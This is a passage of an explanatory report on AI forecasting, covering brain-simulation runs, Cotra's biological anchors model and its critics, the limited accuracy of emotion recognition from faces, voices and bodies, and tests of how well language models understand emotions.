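IBM tested how far a large computer could get without the better scans Kurzweil was waiting for. *Smarter than a cat* (Braverman, 2009) reports that IBM's record run simulated 1.617 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors. Both numbers exceed those for a cat's cortex, which has about 760 million neurons and 6.1 trillion synapses. But the simulation ran between 100 and 1,000 times slower than real time.

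Modha, who led the work, expected to simulate a human-scale cortex by 2019. His team reached that size in 2012, seven years early, with a run on a newer IBM machine that had 530 billion simulated neurons, about six times as many as a human brain, and 137 trillion synapses. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time, so one second of simulated activity took about 26 minutes. The team estimated that running it in real time would have needed more than 10¹⁸ operations per second, which no supercomputer officially reached until 2022.

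Markram objected that IBM's 2009 run used "point neurons", with no branches, no detailed ion channels and trivial synapses, which he said were missing 99.999% of the brain (The Kurzweil Library, *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist*, 2009). In his letter, as reported in eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*, he added that simulating a billion interacting points was no big deal for anyone with a big enough computer. Modha had already conceded that the simulation was not as powerful as a cat's brain "in terms of function", and described it as a scientific instrument. IBM said in 2012 that it had not built a realistic simulation of the human brain.

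Markram was right that the word "cat" was an overstatement. But Sebastian Seung, writing in Scientific American, pointed out that this criticism also weakened the case for Markram's own project. If anybody can solve a huge number of equations and call the result a brain, using more realistic equations doesn't prove much either. Neither project produced a simulation that could do anything a cat does.

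### Biological anchors

IBM's runs simulated the neurons, but the connections between them held no useful knowledge. AI developers add that knowledge by training a network, which means running examples through it and adjusting its numbers until its answers improve. Training a large model takes far more arithmetic than using it for a second, and Moravec and Kurzweil had no estimate of how much arithmetic it would take to train a human-level machine.

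In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to supply one. Her threshold was "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains the model, which works roughly like this:

1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. Cotra used six guesses taken from biology, the "biological anchors", and gave each a weight.
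2. Estimate how fast better methods will reduce that number. Cotra assumed they would halve it every two to three years.
3. Estimate how fast computing will get cheaper. Cotra assumed the price would halve about every two and a half years and eventually level off.
4. Estimate how much a developer will spend on one training run. Cotra assumed a rapid increase to 2025, then a doubling every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's annual output.
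5. For each year, work out the probability that a developer can afford the training.

| Anchor | Median operations to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What one human brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized network that needs little experience per lesson | 10³² | 15% |
| A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized network that needs a moderate amount | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
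| A brain-sized network that needs a great deal | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| What all nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% of the weight went to the possibility that all six guesses were much too low.

The three brain-sized networks differ in how long the AI must act before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. A prediction of the next word can be checked immediately. A model learning to run a research project might need months of experience for each piece of feedback, and Cotra considered delays of up to 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. She called the length of this delay her largest source of uncertainty.

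The lifetime anchor looks oddly high, since a brain that does 10¹⁵ operations per second for 32 years performs only about 10²⁴ in total. Cotra raised that figure because machines are often much less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because the lower figure implied that AI systems that already existed had a good chance of being transformative, which they clearly weren't.

The model gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Two years later she moved her own median to about 2040. She thought that an AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it could speed up everything else. It might also not need the slow kinds of training, since programming mistakes usually show up quickly. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra says that the forecasts she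 had made in January for that year's progress in software engineering already felt much too conservative.

### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". It set off a string of equally long replies, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten. Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers use their operations so differently that knowing how many one needs is almost no help in estimating how many the other needs. He also expected researchers to find fundamentally new methods, which no steady trend in efficiency would capture, and thought somebody would probably find a better one before the 2050s if existing methods needed that long.

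He also made a historical argument, which began with the claim that Moravec had used a brain estimate in 1988 to predict human-level AI around 2010. Other readers thought he had misread Moravec's book, and they seem to be right. Moravec had said that a $10 million supercomputer would have the necessary speed before 2010. His 1998 essay explains that nobody would use such an expensive machine for a job that millions of people could already do, because it was more useful for other work. Moravec's hardware dates were good, but he expected the intelligence itself much later. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, which is still in the future.

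Another suspicion is that Cotra's report simply gave the usual answer. It came out in 2020 and pointed to 2052, 32 years later. *Bio Anchors*, a summary of the debate, discusses Platt's law, the half-joking rule that people always expect human-level AI in about thirty years.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that the model was better for setting limits on the date than for finding it. He argued that training one gigantic network with 2020 methods is close to brute force, so the date when it becomes affordable is roughly the latest plausible date for AI, unless progress stalls. A cleverer method would only bring AI sooner. This is a good defence against the complaint about new methods, but it makes the median of 2052 much less useful for predicting when AI will arrive.

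### Where the anchors went wrong

Alexander returned to the argument in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks the model's headline date now looks about twenty years too late, mostly because Cotra underestimated how quickly training would become more efficient. Her forecasts of spending and the price of computing were fairly close. But she expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and they made it about three times as efficient each year. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective computing grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year instead of 3.6.

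A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. OpenAI's GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor is 10¹¹ times higher. If training compute grew 3.6 times a year, developers would reach that anchor in about 20 years, around 2040. At 10.7 times a year, they would reach it in about 11 years, in 2031. (Cotra's median was later than 2040 because she expected growth to slow and gave weight to higher anchors.) If the anchor were wrong by a factor of ten, the 2031 date would move by only about a year.

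Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on the efficiency of algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and she based her estimate of it mostly on one paper about image recognition. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained at the time that an elaborate model depended on a few numbers like this. He was right, though he was more worried about the price of computing.

David Schneider-Joseph found another weakness, which Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. To estimate how much less efficient AI would be than a brain, Cotra had compared technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 as in 2040, however much AI methods improved in between.

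Alexander still finds the episode encouraging for forecasters, since correcting one number almost repairs the forecast. He also credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI before 2050, but notes that the fundamentally new method hasn't appeared and that progress has come mostly from the steady growth the model described. Critics are less impressed. One AI forecaster recalls changing the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet soon after it came out and getting a median of about 2030. If sensible people can get either 2030 or 2050 from the same model, the model doesn't rule out much. The dispute remains unsettled because the year of Cotra's median forecast hasn't arrived.

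### How well did hardware predict ability?

Moravec's broader claim in 1998, that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster computers, has held up well. Epoch AI points out that many successful AI methods had existed for decades and became competitive only when researchers could run them on much faster machines. Moravec also foresaw that big computers "at the factory", perhaps with 1,000 times the power of a robot's brain, would learn from large sets of examples, and that the maker would copy the results into cheaper machines. If anything, he underestimated how powerful the big computers would be. A cluster of 100,000 leading AI chips from 2024 does about 10²⁰ operations per second, a million times his estimate for a brain.

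However, reaching the brain's estimated computing power was not a useful sign that human-level AI was near. The fastest supercomputers passed Moravec's figure by 2005, Carlsmith's in 2008 and Kurzweil's in 2011, but no program could hold a sensible conversation for long in any of those years. By 2022, a single AI chip costing around $30,000 could do about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, which is Carlsmith's figure for a whole brain.

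AI has also gained human abilities at different times, although a single number for the brain suggests they should arrive more or less together. The evaluation organisation METR measures AI by how long the tasks it can do take a human expert. Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2026 that, by this measure, AI could already do most tasks that take people seconds, was progressing through those that take hours, and had almost reached those that take a day. The graphics card that matches Moravec's estimate can run a smaller model that translates and writes computer code, but nobody has a program that would let it do nearly all of a person's mental work.

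Some forecasters no longer use the brain as a yardstick. The AI Futures Project estimates the computing needed for an automated programmer from METR's measurements of what existing AI can do. The advantage is that the estimate changes as training methods improve. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 59,000 in a decade, more than the 10,000-fold gap between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷.

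## Can machines read feelings from faces, voices and bodies?

Moravec and Kurzweil gave figures for computing power that people could later check, but forecasters who expected machines to recognise feelings rarely gave any figures. Emotion recognition programs are now fairly good at predicting how an observer would label an expression, but much worse at identifying what a particular person feels.

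### From affective computing to dated forecasts

Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, launched the modern field with a 1995 technical report and a 1997 book, both called *Affective Computing*. Greene's *The Ethics of AI and Emotional Intelligence* quotes her definition of affective computing as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotion". Picard wanted computers to recognise emotions and respond to them, so that a teaching program, for example, could tell when a pupil was getting frustrated. She was also interested in wearable sensors that would learn how one person's body changed with their mood. Her research programme had no deadline, so this report gives no verdict on it.

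Companies made bolder forecasts. In 2009 Picard and the computer scientist Rana el Kaliouby founded Affectiva, whose software used webcams to judge how viewers reacted to advertisements. In a 2015 TED talk, el Kaliouby predicted that in five years all our devices would have an "emotion chip" and would notice when we frowned at them. (Experts in Japan had been rating a similar chip since 1997.) But in 2020 ordinary phones and laptops had no such chip and did not react to frowns.

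Fox Business' *Your Phone Might Soon Be Able to Tell You* gives more detail about Gartner's January 2018 forecast on devices and families. Gartner expected software to use the face and voice to detect ten emotions, including jealousy, love and shame, as well as a neutral state. Annette Zimmermann, a Gartner vice president, admitted that no voice assistant could do this yet but thought Google was not far off. She also expected companies to train their systems to recognise the correct emotion whatever a person's age, gender or culture.

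Gartner (2019) predicted that by 2024 "AI identification of emotions" would influence more than half of the online advertisements people see. Greene describes shops that were already choosing advertisements according to shoppers' apparent moods, schools that were measuring pupils' joy, and employers that were analysing job applicants' faces in video interviews. But in one British poll, only 4% approved of using face analysis to monitor applicants' mood and personality.

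### How a program reads a face

A typical system works in three steps:

1. *Find the face.* Software locates the face in an image, marks points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and corrects for tilt and size.
2. *Code the movements.* It estimates which facial muscles have moved. The usual scheme is the Facial Action Coding System, which gives each visible movement a number. Lowering the brows is action unit 4, and tightening the lips is action unit 23.
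3. *Assign a label.* A trained network turns the pattern of movements into a score for each emotion, such as 80% for anger and 10% for disgust.

Many newer systems skip the second step and go straight from the image to the label.

Computers have made good progress in measuring facial movements. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that software agreed with expert human coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed faces seen from the front. In a 2017 contest, developers trained 38 programs on a million images, but accuracy fell below 83% on less controlled photographs. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high when most movements are absent from most pictures. The programs scored below 0.65 on a stricter measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed movements.

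Better cameras and software can fix much of this. The last step has a different problem, which comes from how developers train the network. They collect thousands of pictures and pay people to label each one, usually without anyone asking the people pictured what they felt. The network predicts a label, and the training program adjusts the network so that its prediction is more likely to match the human label next time.

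If a woman scowls because she is concentrating and all the annotators label her "angry", the network scores higher in training for predicting "angry" than for predicting "concentrating". A network with a perfect score would therefore reproduce all the annotators' mistakes. It would have learned how people label expressions, which is useful for some purposes, but it could not detect which labels are wrong.

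Microsoft sold a service called the Emotion API, which took images of a face and returned confidence scores for anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and a neutral state. According to Barrett and colleagues, the company told customers that particular facial expressions communicated these emotions universally.

### Matching the observer or the person

Researchers can measure this problem by testing a program against both observers' labels and people's own reports. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) did this with people handing objects to and from a robot. A model that takes in images and produces text described each person's emotion. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical meaning, its descriptions scored 0.860 against those of outside observers but only 0.693 against the participants' own. The scores come from two separate studies, and participants gave their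 reports after the handover, so faulty memory may explain some of the gap.

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, ran a more careful test on voices and words. They trained models on observers' ratings of podcast recordings by more than 2,000 speakers. They tested the models on 273 monologues by other people, who had rated their own feelings right after speaking. The ratings covered activation (calm to excited) and valence (negative to positive). The table shows agreement on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is a perfect match.

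| What the model predicted | Agreement with observers | Agreement with the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, from the sound of the voice | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Valence, from the words | 0.62 to 0.64 | 0.31 to 0.32 |

The voice model could tell fairly well who sounded excited, but this told it almost nothing about who felt excited.

The models did no worse than the observers whose ratings they were trained on. Averaged over a whole monologue, the observers' ratings showed no positive agreement with the speakers on activation and an agreement of 0.35 on valence. A model trained to copy observers is unlikely to do much better than they do, however large it is.

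Agreement was much higher in a second set of recordings, of actors. But the actors rated their feelings while watching themselves on video, so they were partly observers too. El-Tawil and colleagues know of no other sets of audio recordings in which speakers rated themselves on these scales. This scarcity helps explain why developers rely on observers.

The models did better when people talked about something that mattered to them, and the best agreement on valence reached 0.8 for the most personally significant monologues. This is encouraging, but the researchers used an AI model to judge which monologues were significant and checked only a tenth of its judgements. Also, most of the useful information was in the words. If someone says that their mother is ill, a listener has good reason to think they are unhappy, whatever their voice sounds like.

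### How often do people make the expected face?

Even a perfect reader of faces would fail to read feelings if faces didn't reliably show them. In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, and four other scientists reviewed the evidence on what they call the common view. On this view, people scowl when angry, smile when happy, and so on, regularly enough for someone else to infer the feeling from the face.

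Barrett and colleagues set out four conditions for drawing that conclusion:

- *Reliability*: people make the face most of the time when they have the feeling.
- *Specificity*: they rarely make it otherwise.
- *Generalisability*: the pattern holds across studies, situations and cultures.
- *Validity*: there is independent evidence that the person really has the feeling.

They counted reliability rates of 70% or more as strong evidence and rates of 20% to 39% as weak. The studies they reviewed fell well short of the threshold for strong evidence. An analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants found that people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, with averages for individual emotions ranging from 11% to 35%. Most studies hadn't recorded how often people made the same face without the emotion, so there was no overall figure for specificity.

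Judo winners clearly have something to be happy about, but in two studies, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 gave a full smile that reached the eyes just after winning a match. Interacting with the audience predicted these smiles better than how happy the winners said they were.

Much of the older evidence for universal expressions came from experiments in which researchers showed people posed photographs and asked them to match each one to a word or a story from a short list. If the list doesn't include "puzzled", nobody can describe a scowl that way. When people can choose their own words, agreement falls. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea, for example, consistently took the wide-eyed, gasping face that is supposed to show fear as a threat.

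*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combined studies of six emotions and found that people made the full expected face even less often, in about 13% of cases. Counting partial expressions raised this to 23%. The correlation between how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly they showed it was 0.30, where 1 would be a perfect match.

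In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues studied 604 photographs of professional actors, each responding to a detailed scenario, such as a biker watching a Porsche back into his Harley. Volunteers judged which of 13 emotions each scenario would evoke, and experts coded the actors' facial movements. Only fear, happiness and surprise had the expected expressions with even moderate reliability and specificity. Acted photographs aren't evidence of what people do when they actually feel something, but they make it harder to attribute the low figures from laboratory studies to unexpressive participants.

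Software can also do well on one emotion and fail on another. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* used software to score the facial expressions of people watching videos. The more joy people reported, the more positive their expressions scored. But reported sadness had no significant link to negative expressions, probably in part because people's faces hardly moved during the sad videos.

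Software's accuracy at reading feelings from faces seems to be limited mainly by how much faces reveal. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* reports that people typically classify 15% to 65% of spontaneous expressions correctly, and software 50% to 70%. Programs may already match human observers at this task, but they still make many mistakes.

### What can a scowl reveal about anger?

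To infer anger from a scowl, a program needs an estimate of how likely a scowling person is to be angry. This is easily confused with how often angry people scowl. According to the Waisman Center (2019), Barrett says people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. The newsletter article *What's Not Written on Your Face* reverses the probability when it reports the review as finding that "a scowl indicates anger only 30 percent of the time".

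To work out the likelihood of anger, the program would also need to know how common anger is and how often people scowl for other reasons. Suppose that someone is angry 5% of the time, scowls in 30% of their angry moments, and scowls in 5% of all other moments. (The figures are illustrative.) In 2,000 moments:

- They are angry in 100, and scowl in 30 of those.
- They are not angry in 1,900, and scowl in 95 of those.

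The person scowls 125 times in total and is angry in 30 of them, so a scowl means anger 24% of the time. As a formula:

P(angry | scowl) = (0.30 × 0.05) ÷ (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.24

A camera that spotted every scowl perfectly would miss 70 of the 100 angry moments, and about three in four of its reports of anger would be wrong. It would be right in about 92% of all moments, but a program that always answered "not angry" would be right in 95%.

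A scowl is some evidence of anger, since it raises the probability from 5% to 24%. The setting can matter even more. If people at a complaints desk are angry half the time and scowl at the same rates, a scowl there means anger 86% of the time. A program tested at the desk could therefore look excellent and then fail in an ordinary office, even if the program and the way people scowl stay the same.

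### The case for expressions

Several psychologists think critics have underestimated what faces reveal. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, looked at the figures from Durán and Fernández-Dols and drew the opposite conclusion. They argue that the link between emotion and expression is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology. They think it would have been larger still if the analysis had included more studies, such as those that compare the same person at different times.

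Both sides can be right because they use different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that emotions influence faces, which is what psychologists mainly want to know. But it means differences in feeling account for only about 9% of the variation in expression, which is far too little for a device that has to judge one person at one moment.

Dacher Keltner, a psychologist at Berkeley, and Alan Cowen, founder of the emotion-technology company Hume AI, reply that researchers have been testing the wrong theory. People feel and express many more than six emotions, they say, so showing that six stereotyped faces are unreliable signs of emotion doesn't show that faces carry little information.

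Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, tested whether expressions predict feelings, using 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos of events such as births, accidents and practical jokes. Viewers chose from 34 emotions to describe what they had felt, and human raters and a neural network annotated their expressions. The researchers averaged the reactions to each video and found that the average expression was a good predictor of the average reported feeling, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Expressions predicted at least 12 distinct kinds of feeling.

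This is strong evidence that faces contain more information than tests of six expressions can pick up. But individual reactions varied so much that one person's expression captured only 14.5% of the variation in average expression in the United States, and 3.1% in Japan. The researchers also told viewers to use their faces expressively, because some people in earlier trials had held back. People using their phones don't usually get that instruction. Several of the researchers worked for Hume AI, which has a commercial interest in the answer, though they also published the weaker results for individuals.

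Emotion recognition works better on groups than on individuals, which helps explain why advertisers bought it. An advertiser who wants to know whether an audience found a joke funny can average hundreds of faces, so it matters less that some people smile out of politeness and others are amused without showing it. For Gartner's forecast about families to come true, a device would have had to read one person's feelings correctly.

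Another way to improve these systems is to use more varied labels from more countries. Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, had 5,833 people in six countries imitate expressions from photographs and rate what each one meant, using 48 emotions and mental states. They trained a network on the results and identified 28 distinct kinds of meaning. That is many more than the eight on Microsoft's list, but they still describe what expressions mean to people. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, point out that researchers often confuse how people respond to an expression's appearance with how accurately they can infer the feeling behind it.

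### Would readings from the body help?

Nobody has found a pattern of signals from inside the body that reliably identifies even one emotion, though these signals seem harder to fake than a smile. Barrett and colleagues note that when people get angry, their skin's electrical conductance, which increases with sweat, can rise, fall or stay the same. Individual studies find patterns of heart rate or brain activity that separate anger from fear, but the patterns differ between studies.

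Watches that estimate stress from the heart have the same difficulty, since a heart can race from dread, excitement or climbing stairs. Eiko Fried of Leiden University and colleagues reported in 2025 that stress scores from Garmin watches had almost no relation to the stress that nearly 800 young adults said they felt over three months.

Barrett and colleagues don't conclude that the task is impossible, and they suggest following individuals through many situations and combining their faces, voices, posture and bodily signals with information about where they are and who they are with. Each source might be weak evidence by itself, but together they could let a system learn what a scowl usually means for one person at work. This approach is quite close to the wearable sensors that interested Picard in the 1990s. It is also far more intrusive than a camera in a shop, and people would have to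 keep reporting how they feel for the system to learn from.

### Airport screening and its auditors

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tried a similar idea at American airports, using people instead of machines. It trained officers to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear and deception, and Barrett and colleagues mention that the training included the standard facial expressions. Officers added up points for suspicious behaviour and pulled aside passengers who scored too high.

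The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2010 that officers had sent about 152,000 passengers for extra screening over roughly four years, which led to about 1,100 arrests. Neither the TSA nor the auditors could establish that any of those arrested was a terrorist. In 2013 the auditors reviewed research covering more than 400 studies and found that people detect deception from behaviour about as well as chance, or slightly better. By then the TSA had spent around $900 million on the programme, and the auditors recommended that it limit further funding.

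The TSA shortened its list of suspicious signs to 36. In 2017 the auditors found that it had no valid evidence for 28 of them. Most of the 178 sources the TSA cited, which included news articles and opinion pieces, didn't support using the signs.

The officers were looking for hostile intentions, which are even harder to infer than feelings, so their record doesn't measure how well a machine would detect anger. But the base-rate problem with inferring anger from scowls is much worse here. Terrorists are so rare among air passengers that nearly everyone the officers, or even accurate cameras, identified as frightened would be frightened of something else, such as flying or missing a connection.

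### Microsoft's withdrawal and the European ban

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the part of its face-analysis service that inferred emotions. It closed the feature to new customers at once and gave existing ones a year to stop using it. Natasha Crampton, who led the company's work on responsible AI, cited privacy, the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are, and doubts about whether the inferences would hold across regions and groups of people. Microsoft kept some of the technology for uses such as an app that describes surroundings to blind people.

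The European Union went further with its AI Act, which bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble cites the technology's limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues listed in 2019.

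The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. An employer may not use webcams to track whether staff are miserable. The ban does not cover software that detects anger only from the wording of an email. It also does not cover systems that detect tiredness in drivers, because the guidelines treat tiredness as a physical state. Shops may still analyse their customers' emotions, but the Act classes most systems that do this as high-risk, which brings extra duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those duties until as late as December 2027, but its proposal kept the ban in workplaces and schools.

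These rules can't explain why Gartner's forecasts failed, because both deadlines had passed before the ban took effect.

### Did devices overtake the family?

Families are a lower bar than they sound. The psychologist William Ickes developed a way to measure how accurately people read each other:

1. Two people have a conversation while a camera records them.
2. Each one watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes it down.
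3. Each then watches again. The tape stops at the moments the other person chose, and they guess what the other was thinking or feeling.
4. Independent judges rate how closely the guesses match.

In studies of this kind, strangers typically score about 20% of the possible points, while close friends and married couples score up to about 35%. But Geoff Thomas and colleagues found in 1997 that couples who had been married longer were less accurate, possibly because they paid less attention to each other.

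But this method leaves out much of what a family knows. A sister who can't guess what someone was feeling 40 seconds into a conversation may still know that they have been dreading a hospital appointment all week. To be better than a family at understanding someone's feelings in the ordinary sense, a device would need information about the appointment too.

A fair test would compare a phone's and a relative's guesses about how the same person felt with that person's own reports. Gartner proposed no such test, but its forecast missed on any reasonable reading, because at the end of 2022 most personal devices weren't designed to recognise emotions. One of the few exceptions was Amazon's Halo wristband, which rated how positive and energetic its wearer's voice sounded. Amazon presented this as a way for wearers to learn how they came across to other people, so even this device assessed how they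 sounded rather than how they felt. Amazon stopped supporting Halo in 2023.

The forecast about advertising is also vague, since "influence" could mean almost anything. But Gartner explained that advertisers would go beyond clicks and browsing history to how customers feel "in a specific purchasing moment". In 2024 the large advertising platforms still chose ads based mainly on people's searches, browsing, purchases and location, so the forecast, as Gartner explained it, was wrong.

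| Forecast | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An emotion chip in all our devices (el Kaliouby, 2015) | 2020 | Missed |
| Personal devices know more about a person's emotional state than their family (Gartner, 2018) | 2022 | Missed |
| AI identification of emotions influences more than half of online advertisements (Gartner, 2019) | 2024 | Missed |

Gartner may have been too optimistic about how quickly people adopt new technology of any kind. The same 2018 press release predicted that passwords would account for less than 10% of digital authentications by 2022. That forecast also missed, although the technology to replace passwords already existed. For emotion recognition, slow adoption was only part of the problem. Even if every phone sold in 2022 had contained the best available face-reading software, the software would have predicted how observers would label the owner's expression,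 rather than what the owner felt.

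## Do language models understand emotions, and does that fulfil the forecasts?

El Kaliouby and Gartner expected devices to read feelings through cameras and microphones. The biggest advance since then has come from language models, which learn mainly from text and weren't designed to read emotions. For practical purposes, a model understands emotions if it can work out what someone feels, why, and what would help.

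### How a text predictor learns about feelings

Much of the text that a language model learns to predict is about people, and what people say next depends on how they feel. An angry customer's second sentence will differ from a satisfied customer's. A network that keeps track of the anger will predict that sentence better, and training strengthens whatever improves prediction. The network therefore learns a lot about emotions without a sensor, and without anyone programming a theory of emotion into it.

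Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for this knowledge inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, with a character who feels that emotion.
2. They recorded the network's internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left a pattern typical of that one.
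3. They looked for the patterns in new messages that described a situation without naming the emotion.

The patterns appeared where a person would expect them. A message about a dog that had died that morning activated the pattern for "sad", and one about an eviction notice activated "desperate". In another test, the researchers changed only the number in a sentence about someone's painkiller dose, and the patterns changed with it. A program that only looked for emotional words couldn't have detected the difference. Artificially strengthening a pattern also changed the model's choices, so the network uses this information.

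*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models process emotions mainly in particular layers, in a way that resembles what psychologists call appraisal. In appraisal theory, a person's emotion depends on how they judge an event, for example whether they wanted it and who caused it.

### Five tests of emotional intelligence

Psychologists test people's knowledge of emotions with short stories and fixed answers. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models: DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Copilot 365 and two versions of ChatGPT (4 and o1). Each model took each test ten times. Here is an invented question of the simplest kind:

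> Marta has trained for months for a race. On the morning of the race, a storm forces the organisers to cancel it. What is Marta most likely to feel? (a) Anger (b) Disappointment (c) Guilt (d) Envy (e) Relief

The answer is disappointment, because Marta has lost something she wanted and nobody is to blame. If the organisers had lost her entry form, anger would be a better answer.

| Test | Task | Basis for the right answers | Models | People |
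|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Say what a character most likely feels | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name the two emotions in a longer story | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for a character | Experts' judgement | 78% | 52% |
| GECo Regulation | Say what you would think in a stressful moment at work | Research on which ways of thinking help | 86% | 56% |
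| GECo Management | Say what you would do about another person's emotion at work | Theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

The models averaged 81% and the people 56%. The weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 76%. The human scores came from the studies that first validated the tests, which had 112 to 200 participants each, many of them students.

The comparison is a little unfair to people. The gap is widest, at 30 points, on the two GECo tests, which ask test-takers what they would think or do. Someone who honestly answers that they would brood over a setback loses marks, even if they know that brooding doesn't help, whereas a model has no such habit to report. On the Regulation test, someone who picked answers at random would average 50%, so the human score of 56% is weak evidence of what people know. On the two tests about what a character feels, the gap is still large, at 18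 points.

A more important limitation is that Marta is fictional. A real runner with a sore knee might be relieved when the race is cancelled, but that answer would be wrong on the test. A high score shows that a model can identify what people typically feel in a situation, which is useful but doesn't reveal what a particular person feels.

### Newer models, voices and video

Some newer tests have been much harder, even for newer models. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 480 questions they wrote in Chinese and English. Gemini had the highest average on the questions with fixed answers, at 64% in Chinese and 57% in English. The models did worst on hidden emotions, where none scored above 38% in English.

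One question described a senior employee who called a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without saying how to improve it. The junior colleague asked whether the senior employee had any specific suggestions. Most models answered that the junior colleague felt aggrieved, but the official answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. Reasonable people could disagree about which is right, so some of the low scores may reflect debatable official answers.

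Models that process sound can also use tone of voice, but not yet very well. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most reliable all-round judge of recordings. The models it tested were still weak at naming the emotion in a voice, especially when they had to choose from a long list of overlapping emotions.

*EmoS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could listen to a conversation and grade the last reply from 1 (unusable) to 4 (excellent). GPT-4o-Audio, an older model, chose the right grade about 53% of the time, well below the human score. A specialised model that Wang and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of examples reached 83.8%, close to the human level. The general models' low scores therefore seem to come largely from a lack of suitable training. However, most of the voices were synthetic, and another language model had written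 the replies and proposed the grades, so the specialised model had partly learned to reproduce that model's grading.

*E³mo-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 70% at recognising the emotion people express in a video and 67% at predicting the emotion a video produces in viewers. When models had to compare two videos, the best scores were only about 55%.

These tests mostly check whether a model agrees with observers, and by that standard language models can do well with ordinary speech too. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* compared Gemini 3.5 Flash with six human raters on 450 utterances from therapy sessions. Agreement averaged 0.74, where 1 is perfect. But the raters judged how the speakers came across, and the speakers might have disagreed with them.

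### When the person supplies the answer

A few studies have compared how models and human judges read people's emotions with what those people said about their own emotions. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 Americans supplied 729 of their own social media posts and marked the emotions in each, choosing from a list of 27 and a neutral option. Five language models and several human judges then labelled the same posts. Some judges matched the post's writer in age group, gender and race, and others differed on at least two of the three.

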